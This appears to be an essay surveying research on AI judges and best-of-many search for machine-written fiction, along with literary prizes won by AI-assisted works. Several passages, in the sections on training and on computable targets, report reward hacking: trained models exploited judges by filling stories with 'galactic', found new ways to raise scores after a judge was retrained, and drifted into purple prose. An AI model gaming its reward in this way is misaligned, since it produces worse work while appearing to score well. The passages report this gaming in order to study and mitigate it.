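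Prompted judges often change their verdict when the two stories swap places. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues had professional screenwriters label over 4,000 pairs, then showed each pair to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in both orders. Gemini's verdict matched the screenwriters' label in both orders for only about 1,400 pairs, or roughly 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a separate test, its accuracy was 60%. If it was about as accurate on these pairs, its verdict must have changed with the order in about half of them.

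### Whose preferences the tests measure

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others reply with stories. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Early replies have longer to collect votes, so the researchers used only pairs in which the later story won. They also required at least ten votes per story and a clear lead for the winner. When they read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke, which might not be what a magazine editor wants.

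The test in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) is based on scores from 11 paid annotators, who had eight hours of training and rated machine-written texts in English and Chinese from 0 to 3. A pair of texts was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least a point. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and tried to match the pairs for length, so that the texts in each pair would differ only in creative quality. Fiction is one of eight genres in the test, which also covers documents such as meeting minutes and advertisements.

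Li and colleagues tested judges on 500 further pairs, in which screenwriters chose between two continuations of a story.

| Test | Who chose | Pairs | Best trained judge | Best prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Forum voters | 2,480 | 78% | 73% |
| Ying and colleagues, English, all genres | Trained annotators | 1,200 | 82% | 69% |
| Li and colleagues | Screenwriters | 500 | 68% | 62% |

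The 82% in the second row is exceptional. The same judge scored 73% on the Chinese pairs, and the two other generative judges scored between 50% and 63% across the two languages. Four judges that output a single score averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. That average may be unreliable, because two of the four have almost identical results in every English genre, which looks like a copying error. One of the four was also a judge for mathematics. Bradley–Terry judges trained on stories reached 78% in LitBench, so the poor average is only weak evidence against the method.

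The 14 prompted judges that Ying and colleagues tested averaged 53% accuracy on English fiction and 66% on Chinese fiction. The texts within the Chinese pairs differed more in quality, with median scores of 3 and 1 compared with 3 and 2 in English. This may have made them easier to judge, although the same judges did no better on Chinese texts overall. Ying and colleagues stress that a judge's accuracy can vary by more than 40 percentage points between genres, but some genres have very few pairs. Nearly all the results for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests about eleven pairs.

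A judge that agrees with one group of readers may not agree with another. Fein and colleagues' Bradley–Terry judge matched forum voters 78% of the time, while Li and colleagues' matched screenwriters only 54% of the time. The judges also had different training data, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the readers. The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. The accuracy of Fein and colleagues' generative judge fell to 72% when it wrote out a comparison before deciding, but Li and colleagues' best judge also wrote out a comparison first.

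### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Trained judges may do better than prompted ones partly because people can't fully describe what they like. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using votes from the same Reddit forum. They used several automatic methods to find criteria that predict votes, such as whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. A model then scored each story on these criteria. With eight criteria, the scores ranked the more popular of two stories higher 61% of the time. With 144 criteria, they did so 67% of the time, and the researchers estimated that further criteria would add almost nothing.

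A model trained directly on the stories and votes reached 79% accuracy. Some of its advantage came from cues unrelated to quality, and correcting for these lowered its accuracy to about 73%. It still did better than the written criteria, which fits Sibley's view that no list of plain features can establish that a work is good. The result also shows that a program can learn some of what the criteria leave out.

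When several people had replied to the same prompt, the trained model also picked the readers' favourite about six percentage points more often than the criteria did. Spangher and colleagues warn that a small difference in overall accuracy can matter a lot when the candidates are close.

Their data also cover academic papers, where the features that predict citations matched only weakly with those that predict prizes. If popularity and expert opinion differ similarly for fiction, a search guided by forum votes will find stories that are popular on the forum, but not necessarily ones that experts would rate highly.

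### The judge that scored 94% and 54%

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to pick the best of four stories on the same premise, so guessing would score 25%. The test has 1,133 groups of four stories. In 624 of these groups, models wrote all the stories and four other models scored them. Students of English ranked the stories in the 230 groups where the scores disagreed most and checked the models' rankings in the other 394. If a student couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood.

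The other 509 groups each contained one story by a person from the Reddit forum. The researchers assumed this story was the best and asked the students only to confirm it. They dropped 91 groups for which the students were unsure.

GPT-4o, the best existing judge, chose correctly in 66.3% of the groups. The better version of the researchers' own judge, StoryReward, reached 75.0%. These figures can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs, because a judge that got each of three independent comparisons right 87% of the time would pick the best of four stories only about 66% of the time.

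A judge described in an appendix scored 94% when models wrote all four stories and 54% when a person wrote one of them. The judge was a general model, unrelated to StoryReward, using a grading method that Cyril Chhun and colleagues published in 2024. In most of the groups written entirely by models, the "correct" answer began as the verdict of other models with grading prompts, so the 94% partly measures how often models agree with one another.

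The 54% is twice what guessing would achieve, but the judge ranked a machine story above the human one in nearly half the groups. Some of these choices may have been reasonable. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people to rate 100 human stories from the forum and 100 stories by newer models, without saying which were which. On a scale of 1 to 5, the human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference small enough to be chance. Xia and colleagues' students were instead confirming an answer the researchers already expected.

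### Choosing one draft from 16 or 64

Xia and colleagues also used StoryReward for best-of-many search in two experiments with different final graders. In the first, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two people independently ranked the 16 stories, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. StoryReward and several other judges then each picked a story. In each head-to-head comparison, StoryReward chose the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time.

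People ranked the drafts without using StoryReward's scores, so the final grading was independent of the selection. But the researchers compared StoryReward only with other judges. They didn't report how its choices ranked among the 16 drafts or how much better they were than a draft picked at random, so the results don't show how much a reader would gain from the search.

The second experiment used a smaller Llama model, again with 16 drafts per prompt. Stories chosen by the two versions of StoryReward averaged 2.72 and 2.51, while those chosen by other judges averaged between 2.24 and 2.36. The final grader, the prompted method that had scored 94% and 54%, was separate from StoryReward but not fully independent of it, because about half of StoryReward's roughly 100,000 training pairs also had labels from language models. If language models share a bias towards a certain kind of prose, StoryReward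 and the grader could both have it, and a high score wouldn't show that people would rate the stories highly too.

In a harder test by Fein and colleagues, two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the researchers' trained judge picked the best and the worst. Between 10 and 13 online workers compared each pair, and they chose the judge's top pick 57% of the time and its bottom pick 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge in LitBench, did no better than chance.

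That is a weak result for a judge with 78% accuracy. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, the drafts that such a judge scores highest and lowest out of 64 should differ by about 3.6 standard deviations in true quality. Even readers as inconsistent as those in Chhun and colleagues' study of engagement would then choose the top draft over the bottom one about nine times in ten. Either the judge worked much less well on machine drafts than on the human stories it had learned from, or the drafts were so similar in quality that readers could hardly tell which was better. For the second explanation to be enough alone, the drafts would have to vary in quality only about 15% as much as Chhun and colleagues' stories did.

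### Length, ornament and machine prose

In the forum data, the longer story was the more popular one in 65% of pairs. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until this was true of only half. A judge trained without this correction chose the longer story in most cases. It also did worse on the balanced test than the judge trained on the 43,827 remaining pairs, even though it was trained on more than a million.

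Ornate style can mislead language models prompted to judge stories. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports an experiment by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, who gave OpenAI's GPT models increasingly far-fetched variations of a simple text. The models consistently rated "pseudo-literary" nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. A wide search is likely to produce some drafts of this kind, and a judge with this bias would rank them near the top.

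Tutone and colleagues found the clearest preference for machine prose. Their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same 200 stories as the human readers on eleven qualities, such as fluency and surprise, and gave the machine stories higher average marks on all eleven. It hadn't written any of the stories, so its bias seems to be towards machine writing in general rather than its own.

The judge gave every machine story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality, fluency and three other qualities. For a search, these perfect marks matter even more than the bias, because if a thousand drafts all get full marks, choosing the top one is the same as choosing at random. Having the judge compare drafts in pairs might help, since it would then have to pick one.

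The program did vary its marks for the human stories, but they matched readers' opinions poorly. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking, agreement was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. With only about two readers per story, even an excellent judge would have fallen well short of 1, but that is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 0.01. Tutone and colleagues tested only this one judge, so stronger models may do better.

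Training a judge on human writing can create the opposite problem. When Xia and colleagues first trained StoryReward to prefer human stories to machine ones, it picked the best of four stories less than 30% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. They suspected that it had learned to recognise superficial signs of human writing, which are little help in comparing two machine drafts. They fixed this by having a model write both stories in each pair, with the human text as a guide for only one. The stories that the final version prefers still mix very short and very long sentences slightly more than the stories marked as best do.

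### Why close drafts are harder to rank

A judge tested on pairs of very unequal stories looks more accurate than it would be in a search. Under the bell-curve model, a judge that ranks 75% of random pairs correctly will prefer the better of two stories with probability Φ(0.71*g*), where *g* is the difference in their quality in standard deviations. Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *x* standard deviations above the mean.

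| Difference in quality | Chance of choosing the better story |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 92% |
| 1 standard deviation | 76% |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 58% |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 53% |

The best and second-best of 1,000 drafts differ by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so this judge would rank them correctly only 58% of the time. All the tests above leave out some close comparisons, either by requiring a clear lead in votes or scores or by dropping cases that the annotators found difficult. Excluding them makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the kind of comparison that a search depends on at the end.

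Xia and colleagues found that StoryReward did well when one of the four stories was human but lagged behind when models wrote all four. They suggested that picking the best of several good, similar machine stories remains a challenge.

### The case for judge models

Better training data has raised accuracy considerably. The 8-billion-parameter model behind the better version of StoryReward scored 53.5% on the StoryAlign test before it was trained on stories and 75.0% afterwards. Li and colleagues' judge also improved, from 64.5% to 68.3%, as they increased its size from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompted judges in these tests were models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be more accurate. However, Ying and colleagues found that models with extra reasoning had no consistent advantage.

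Human readers also disagree, which limits the score that any judge could get. In Chhun and colleagues' study, one reader's engagement score had a reliability of 0.22. Under the bell-curve model, two readers with that reliability would agree on which of two stories is more engaging only 57% of the time. Under that model, a judge that knew the average opinion of all readers perfectly would still match a single reader only about 66% of the time. For experts, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists agreement of between 0.27 and 0.66 on pass-or-fail questions about 48 stories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

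An accuracy of 68% may therefore be close to the limit if each label is one person's opinion, but far from it if each label combines many people's opinions. LitBench's labels come from forum votes, which combine many readers' opinions, so its 78% leaves more room for improvement than it would if each label were one reader's choice.

A judge that can't reliably pick the best draft can still produce a useful shortlist. The bell-curve model estimates that a judge with 75% accuracy, given 1,000 drafts, would rank the best one first about one time in eight and in its top 50 about four times in five. An editor could read 50 drafts of 3,000 words in under ten hours, compared with 192 hours for all 1,000. This works only if the judge's errors are mostly random. If it consistently underrates the kind of story the editor wants, the best draft may not reach the shortlist, and the editor would have to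 read some of the rejected drafts to find out.

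## What is gained by choosing among machine drafts

A shortlist of 50 drafts is worth reading only if the best draft on it is clearly better than an ordinary one. Under the bell-curve model, the average gain over a random draft is

expected gain = *ρ* × *σ* × E[max of *N*]

where *ρ* is the judge's correlation with true quality and *σ* is the spread of quality among the drafts. Premise 4, that literary quality has no check like Lean, concerns only *ρ*. If the drafts are nearly identical, *σ* is close to zero, so search may do poorly on fiction because of the writer, whatever the quality of the judge.

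### How alike the drafts are

In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening and had it write 100 continuations. None resembled Kafka's ending. In 50, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he says the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. Any one of them might seem reasonably fresh to someone who hadn't read the others.

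To measure the repetition, the researchers cut stories into short segments and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point. GPT-4 then checked how many contained a plot event similar to the one in the segment. A segment's score is a weighted average of −log(share of continuations with the event), with more weight on continuations that start early in the story. An event in half the continuations scores 0.7, and one in a twentieth of them scores 3.0.

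The study scored stories based on 50 prompts from a Reddit forum and 50 summaries of television episodes, with lower scores for plots that the models often repeated. Human stories scored far higher than those by GPT-4 or Llama 3. Drawing samples from both models instead of one would barely have helped, because GPT-4's continuations contained Llama's plot events nearly as often as Llama's own did. Some of the human stories may have been in the models' training data, but memorising them would have led the models to repeat their plots, which would have lowered the human scores. Both models are now old, and newer ones may repeat themselves less.

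*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, reports a broader similarity in machine writing. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper reported that the answers formed two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. It also compared answers to other open-ended requests by converting each answer into a list of numbers and measuring how closely the lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. Even with a token-sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8.

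That figure is less striking than it looks. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Two metaphors about time, for example, share a subject and a style even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. The effect is still real, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

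The re-analysis also corrected the example. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so one idea dominated and many others were rare. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Nobody knows how many people would choose the river, a common metaphor since Heraclitus. The team tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

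All this evidence is about similarity, but the gain from choosing among drafts depends on how much their quality varies. Stories that share a plot can still be told well or badly, and having different plots doesn't prevent them from being equally dull. One simple way to connect similarity with quality is to divide the variance in quality into a part due to the plot and a part due to everything else. If the plot accounts for a share *c* of the variance and every draft has the same plot, the standard deviation of quality falls from *σ* to *σ*√(1 − *c*). With *c* = 0.75, it falls by half.

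### Why preference training narrows the output

Developers commonly train a model on human preferences before releasing it. In a standard version of this training, the ideal result is a model that gives each text a probability proportional to

*p*(text) × exp(*r*/*β*)

where *p* is the probability before training, *r* is the judge's score, and *β* controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. Texts that score slightly higher gain probability at the expense of the rest, and a small *β* makes the effect large.

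Raters' preferences can make this worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "typicality bias", in which people who compare texts tend to prefer the more familiar one. Suppose several endings are equally good, but the score includes a familiarity bonus of *α* × log *p*. Training then raises each probability *p* to the power 1 + *α*/*β* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one ending starts at 30%, seven others start at 10% each, and *α* is twice *β*, the power is 3 and the first ending's probability rises to 79%.

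Narrowing happens outside fiction too. *PRISM* (2026) describes how repeated samples from trained models return to the same few kinds of answer, which makes rarer and stronger ones harder to find, and it tries to restore variety in mathematics and programming too. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also notes that sampling more proofs helps only if they try different lines of reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model solves when given many attempts. So narrow output can't by itself explain why search works better for proofs. It hurts fiction more in one respect, since a valid proof remains valid even if it resembles 999 others.

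### Asking for variety

The simplest remedy is to change the request. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings, using 15 recent models and twelve subjects. In one rewording, they asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the answers whose idea a model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers could not be classified. The team didn't measure whether the metaphors were better.

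Verbalized Sampling is another method that needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program then draws one according to those probabilities. Because the model writes all the jokes in one list, it has to produce alternatives to its most likely answer. The probabilities may not add much, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, a 2026 paper on getting varied answers, found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse. With a limit of 100 answers to simple questions, one version of the method covered slightly more of the possible answers than a plain list did with Llama, but fewer with GPT-4o.

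A list of jokes fits in one reply, but a thousand complete stories don't. A writer could instead ask for a list of plots and have the model develop each one separately. This would address the repetition that Xu and colleagues measured, but it would improve the final choice only if some of the unusual plots were good.

### Twenty edits of one paragraph

The best evidence that selection improves machine writing comes from Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025). They trained a judge on about 1,000 model-written paragraphs and professional writers' edits of them, with quality scores for both versions. The edits removed clichés, needless explanation and similar faults.

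GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B then produced 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. For each draft, a version of the same model trained on the professional edits wrote 20 edited versions, and the judge scored them all. Nine professional writers ranked sets of three texts: the first draft, a random edit and the highest-scoring edit. Three writers ranked each set, giving 300 rankings.

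| Text | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edit with the highest score | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

Editing without selection improved the average rank by 0.17, and selection improved it by a further 0.51. Selection may contribute more than this, because the edit used for comparison was picked at random only from edits that scored at least as well as the first draft. The writers preferred the selected text more strongly for fiction than for non-fiction.

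The judge and the writers agreed on which of two texts was better 66% of the time. When the scores differed by half a point or less, a single writer agreed with the judge only 55% of the time. With a gap of more than three points, agreement rose to 80%.

The random-edit baseline makes this test more informative than the search by Xia and colleagues, which had none. But Chakrabarty and colleagues tested short passages, and all 20 candidates were revisions of the same draft. A judge can spot a cliché within a paragraph, but the result doesn't show that a judge could recognise the best plot or ending among 20 separate stories.

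Good content may matter more than selection. Chakrabarty and colleagues added paragraphs by prize-winning authors and creative-writing students to the judge's training, then used the judge to score writing by several models. With briefs of about 30 words, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 out of 10. With briefs of 150 to 200 words that supplied the content in detail, the newer models reached about 7. Students writing from the same detailed briefs had a median of 8.6. These scores come from the judge rather than from readers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

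### A worked example

Suppose a judge picks the better of two drafts 66% of the time, as in that experiment, and chooses from 20 drafts. The correlation between the judge's assessments and quality is then sin(0.16π), or 0.48, and E[max of 20] is 1.87. Suppose also that readers' marks out of 10 have a standard deviation of 1 point when the plots differ, but only 0.5 when every draft has the same plot. The two standard deviations are invented, but they match the earlier case where the plot accounts for 75% of the variance.

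With one plot, the expected gain is 0.48 × 0.5 × 1.87, or 0.45 points. The table compares three ways to improve on this, each changing one thing.

| Search | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|
| 20 drafts with one plot, judge with 66% accuracy | 0.45 |
| The same, with 1,000 drafts | 0.78 |
| The same, with a judge with 80% accuracy | 0.76 |
| The same, with a different plot for each draft | 0.90 |

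Varying the plots gains more here than writing 50 times as many drafts. But the formula measures the gain over the average draft, and asking for unusual plots may lower that average. With these numbers, variety helps as long as the average falls by less than 0.45 points.

Under the model, a perfectly accurate reader would prefer the selected draft to a random one about 75% of the time, whatever the value of *σ*. In the experiment, the selected edit had an average rank of 1.58, which means it won about 71% of its comparisons with the other two texts. The agreement is only rough, since the writers' judgements vary and one of the other texts was the first draft. But it suggests the formula is a reasonable guide for a small search of this kind.

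### Training a writer on a judge's scores

Searching through drafts doesn't change the model, so every new story needs another search. Developers can instead use a judge's scores to train the model, much as AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean had accepted. If this works, later drafts are better on average.

Li and colleagues used their judge, which agreed with screenwriters 68% of the time, to further train a 72-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a large amount of fiction. For each request, the model wrote several continuations of a story, and a program chose one at random as a reference. Continuations that the judge preferred to the reference earned +1, and the rest earned −1. People then compared the trained model with others on 300 new requests.

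| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before this training | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained with a Bradley–Terry judge | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

In another comparison, two models differed only in the judge used to train them. One was trained with the Bradley–Terry judge, which had matched screenwriters just 54% of the time. People preferred the model trained with the better judge 62.7% of the time, which is good evidence that a more accurate judge leads to stories people like more.

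The experiment provides limited evidence about writing a story from scratch, for two reasons. Each request supplied the characters, the earlier plot and an outline of what should happen next, so the model didn't have to invent the plot. Also, only some of the judge's training labels came from screenwriters. Others were labels that language models agreed on, so the judge may have learned some of those models' preferences too.

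Longer training can make a model's writing worse, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a newer model on 12,414 story prompts, using a Bradley–Terry judge from the LitBench project. The judge's score kept rising through 200 rounds of training, but the model's score on a separate creative writing test peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

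One story about a galactic empire may be good, but the judge scores each story separately, so its scores don't reflect that all the others are about the same thing. In this case training damaged both factors in the formula, because the scores became a worse guide to quality and the stories became more alike.

To counter this, the researchers had another model look through samples during training, describe habits that the judge seemed to reward, and subtract points for them. The final score on the outside test rose to 60.5, although the original judge gave these stories lower marks. Retraining the judge was less successful. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, the researchers retrained it with about 15,000 added pairs that exposed the known bad habits, but the model found new ways to raise its score. The outside writing test also uses a program to assign marks, so readers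 have confirmed neither the decline nor the recovery.

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) did ask readers. It also used a language model as a judge to train a model with 9 billion parameters. The judge followed a detailed marking scheme that gave credit for qualities such as character and voice and took off points for faults such as cliché. A different judge then marked the results with the same scheme. The average score rose from 18.5 to 52.1, compared with 42.8 for a model three times the size.

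Two readers then rated 60 texts by the three models without knowing which model wrote each one, and the researchers used the ratings to compare the models head to head. With ties counted as half a win, the trained model beat its original version 67.5% of the time but beat the larger model only 51.2% of the time. Readers confirmed that training had improved the model, but not that it now wrote better than the larger one. The study was small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the second figure, and some of the requests weren't for stories.

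The readers' comments suggest one reason for the difference. They found some of the prose overloaded with jargon and effects, and one called a story's puns too "try hard". The researchers had already added a penalty for overwrought language, because models trained to earn the positive marks kept producing purple prose. The GPT models in the experiment reported by The Star showed a similar bias toward ornate nonsense.

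### Targets that a program can compute

Some researchers choose among drafts using a quantity that a program can calculate, rather than asking a judge whether a story is good. Xu and colleagues used their score for unusual plot events. They had GPT-4 write one story piece by piece, sampling 100 versions of each piece and keeping the one with the highest score. They thought the result was more interesting than a story written in one go, but it took 2,000 times as many calls to the model.

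The plot chosen by the search was as unusual as that of a human story when measured against 20 alternative continuations. Against 100 continuations, which can reveal rarer repetition, it scored 3.8 and the human story scored 10.2, so the search had partly exploited the coarseness of the first measurement. In a separate test, the scores correlated at 0.55 with how surprising four readers found each segment, but a surprising event can still make a bad story.

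Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used real novels to supply a target. A model reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. The reward depends on how much the plan helps a second, unchanged model predict the chapter that the author actually wrote:

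improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it) × 100

Perplexity measures uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens. If the plan reduces it from 13 to 12.7, a 2.3% improvement, it earns the full reward of 1. Smaller improvements earn less, and anything below 0.05% earns nothing. The method needs books but no human ratings, and the researchers used 30 books published in 2024 or later.

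People who work in creative writing then compared chapters written from different plans. They preferred chapters based on the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters based on an untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. Each comparison had only 20 judgements, so the second result could easily be chance. Across 60 judgements, the correlation between the improvement and readers' preferences was 0.33. With a smaller model, readers preferred the untrained plans for creativity and language. In initial tests, readers almost always preferred the author's real chapter to a machine's.

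Training a model directly on the authors' chapters worked much worse, because the chapters it wrote became repetitive. Rajendhran and colleagues' model failed in a similar way when they trained it to imitate human stories. Rewarding a useful plan seems to avoid some of this problem, and *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) has since used the same reward.

The reward measures whether a plan predicts what one author did, which is a reasonable sign that the model has understood the story. But a plan for an equally good chapter with different events may earn nothing. For Kafka's story, the reward would favour a plan in which the policeman refuses to help, only because Kafka wrote it that way. The reward also can't be used to choose among drafts of a new story, because there is no existing next chapter to compare them with.

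## Machine-written fiction chosen by people

A person, rather than a program, can choose among the samples. A writer can generate a few dozen drafts, read them all and send the best one to a competition, where a jury chooses again. Works made partly this way have won literary prizes, and in some blind tests readers have preferred machine prose to human prose. These results are the best evidence against the claim that search works poorly for fiction. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists prizewinners whose authors used AI or are suspected of using it. What the disclosed cases show depends on how many drafts there were, who chose among them, and how much of the winning text a machine wrote.

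### A poetry prize for GPT-2

In 2021 a book of machine-written poems won Zlatá vlna, an annual prize for the best new Slovak poetry book. According to Yu, the poet Zuzana Husárová and the programmer Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems. Slovak Design Center's *Zuzana Husárová* confirms the award. GPT-2 wrote poorly, and its stories scored well below human ones in the study by Chhun and colleagues, so much of the credit must go to the two people who chose the poems.

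Short poems suit this method. If each poem had 100 words and the pair kept one in ten, they would have read 600 poems to fill a book of 60, which takes less than four hours at the usual reading speed for fiction. A poem also doesn't need a plot that stays coherent for thousands of words, and an odd jump between two lines may improve it.

The prize went to the book "to the surprise of many", according to the introduction to Hostová, in *Yes, and It Sometimes Is Like That, You Embrace Your Existence*. The book's credited author is the network, Liza Gennart, so the judges probably knew how it was made and may have been rewarding the idea as well as the poems. The same is true of *ReRites*, twelve books of poetry that David Jhave Johnston selected and edited from a neural network's output. It won a 2022 award for electronic literature, a field where people expect experiments with machines.

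### The Hoshi award

Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award is for stories that show scientific imagination. Nikkei, the newspaper company that runs it, accepts entries by machines as long as a person acts as their guardian or agent.

In 2022 the award came close to a best-of-many search. Kamome Ashizawa, a data analyst, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and one of them won an Excellence Award. But Yu reports that Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story personally, with a little help from AI, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. If all 101 had been equally likely to win, the mostly human story would have won only about 1% of the time. The result counts against the machine-generated stories and suggests that the judges could tell the difference.

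Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Deepens Over Japan ChatGPT Literature Award Win* gives a different account, based on an interview in the Mainichi newspaper. It reports that Ashizawa submitted 100 stories, including the winner, and produced all of them with ChatGPT. The article must be wrong about the tool, because OpenAI released ChatGPT months after the prize.

Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026) counts 491 partly machine-made stories among 2,107 entries, up from 93 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the Grand Prix winner, had used AI. Nikkei's rules for that year allowed only one story per person, so nobody could repeat Ashizawa's mass entry. The judges didn't receive entrants' personal details.

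If stories made with AI had been no more likely to win than the others, the chance that at least three of the four winners used it would have been about 4%. But the 2,107 entries include a junior division. If a third of the entries were junior and none of those used AI, the chance would be 13%. Good writers may also have been more willing to try AI, or to admit using it. Yu's notes show that the three winners who used AI did so in very different ways.

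| Story | Prize | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| *Genome Tower*, by Shamizui | Grand Prix | Apparently only the name of a fictional disease |
| *Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.*, by En Shijima | Excellence Award | Enough that Shijima compared the work to "choosing" rather than "writing" |
| *Erinnerung*, by Rino Takinouchi | Excellence Award | Early material, which Takinouchi corrected and extended, with a new title and ending |

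*Genome Tower* is a human story by ordinary standards. The other two are better evidence for human selection and rewriting. According to AI Business's *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*, the award bans verbatim machine text and requires entrants to keep records of how they worked, so no winner should be an unedited sample.

One of the six final judges in 2026 was Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher whose own project had once aimed to win the award with a machine-written story. Matsubara had told Dentsu-ho, a publication of the advertising company Dentsu, that a good novel is hard to define because fiction has no clear result like winning at shogi or go.

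### Winners that a machine mostly wrote

AI wrote all the prose of *The Land of Machine Memories*, which Shen Yang entered in a Chinese science-fiction competition in 2023. The organiser had invited Shen and hid the experiment from the judges, who gave the story a second prize. This blind test is useful, but it was easy to pass. Yu notes that 18 stories shared the second prize and that 90 of roughly 200 entries won something. Shen made this one story through 66 rounds of prompts, which AI Business says took three hours, so the rounds don't count as independent drafts.

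In 2025, a Japanese web novel won both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award in a fantasy competition run by the publisher AlphaPolis, although its author said that AI had made a large majority of it. Automaton's *AI generated isekai novel that won a literary contest grand prize* reports that AlphaPolis then cancelled the printed book and a manga adaptation. Isekai is a genre in which the hero moves to another world. Its readers expect familiar devices, so a model's tendency to repeat common plots may do less harm there than in literary fiction. Even so, this is the strongest example of machine fiction winning a prize, because both the organisers and the readers chose the novel over human competitors.

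The best-known case, Rie Qudan's novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, is much weaker. It won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most important literary awards, in 2024. Qudan first guessed that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT, then reduced this to about one page out of 143, where an AI character answers questions. *Qudan Rie*, a Nippon.com article, reports that an advertising magazine then asked Qudan for a story written 95% by AI and 5% by the author. The story, "Shadow Rain", appeared online with the long exchange of prompts that produced it, so readers can see how much direction the AI needed.

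### Good text or noisy jury

A story may win a prize partly because it is good and partly because the jury's judgement is noisy and some story has to win. Like the judge with 75% accuracy described earlier, a jury can usually pick a strong entry from 1,000 but seldom the best. A prize is therefore good evidence that a story stands out from its competitors, but weak evidence that it was the best of them.

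The significance of a prize also depends on the competitors. Second prize in a contest where almost half the entries win something shows much less than a Grand Prix among thousands. Lists of prizewinners also leave out the failures, as announcements of solved mathematics problems often do. Of the 491 partly machine-made Hoshi entries, three won in the general division.

The number of drafts behind each winner is usually missing as well. Yu's list gives it for Ashizawa but for hardly anyone else. A competition can still search widely because it divides the reading among many people. If each of the 491 entrants had read ten drafts and submitted the best, they would have filtered nearly 5,000 drafts before the jury read any. But at ten drafts each, searching ten times as many drafts would take about ten times as many entrants.

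Writers can also consider more possibilities without reading more by making choices before there is a full draft. Asia Business Daily describes a guide in which Ashizawa asks ChatGPT for five ideas, picks one, has it invent the characters, and then asks for the story. A writer who chooses from five short options at each of four stages reads 20 options but selects one of 625 possible combinations. This resembles proving a theorem one lemma at a time, except that nothing confirms that a stage has gone well. A promising idea may still lead to a dull story, and the writer may not find out until the story is written.

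### Expert writers against fine-tuned models

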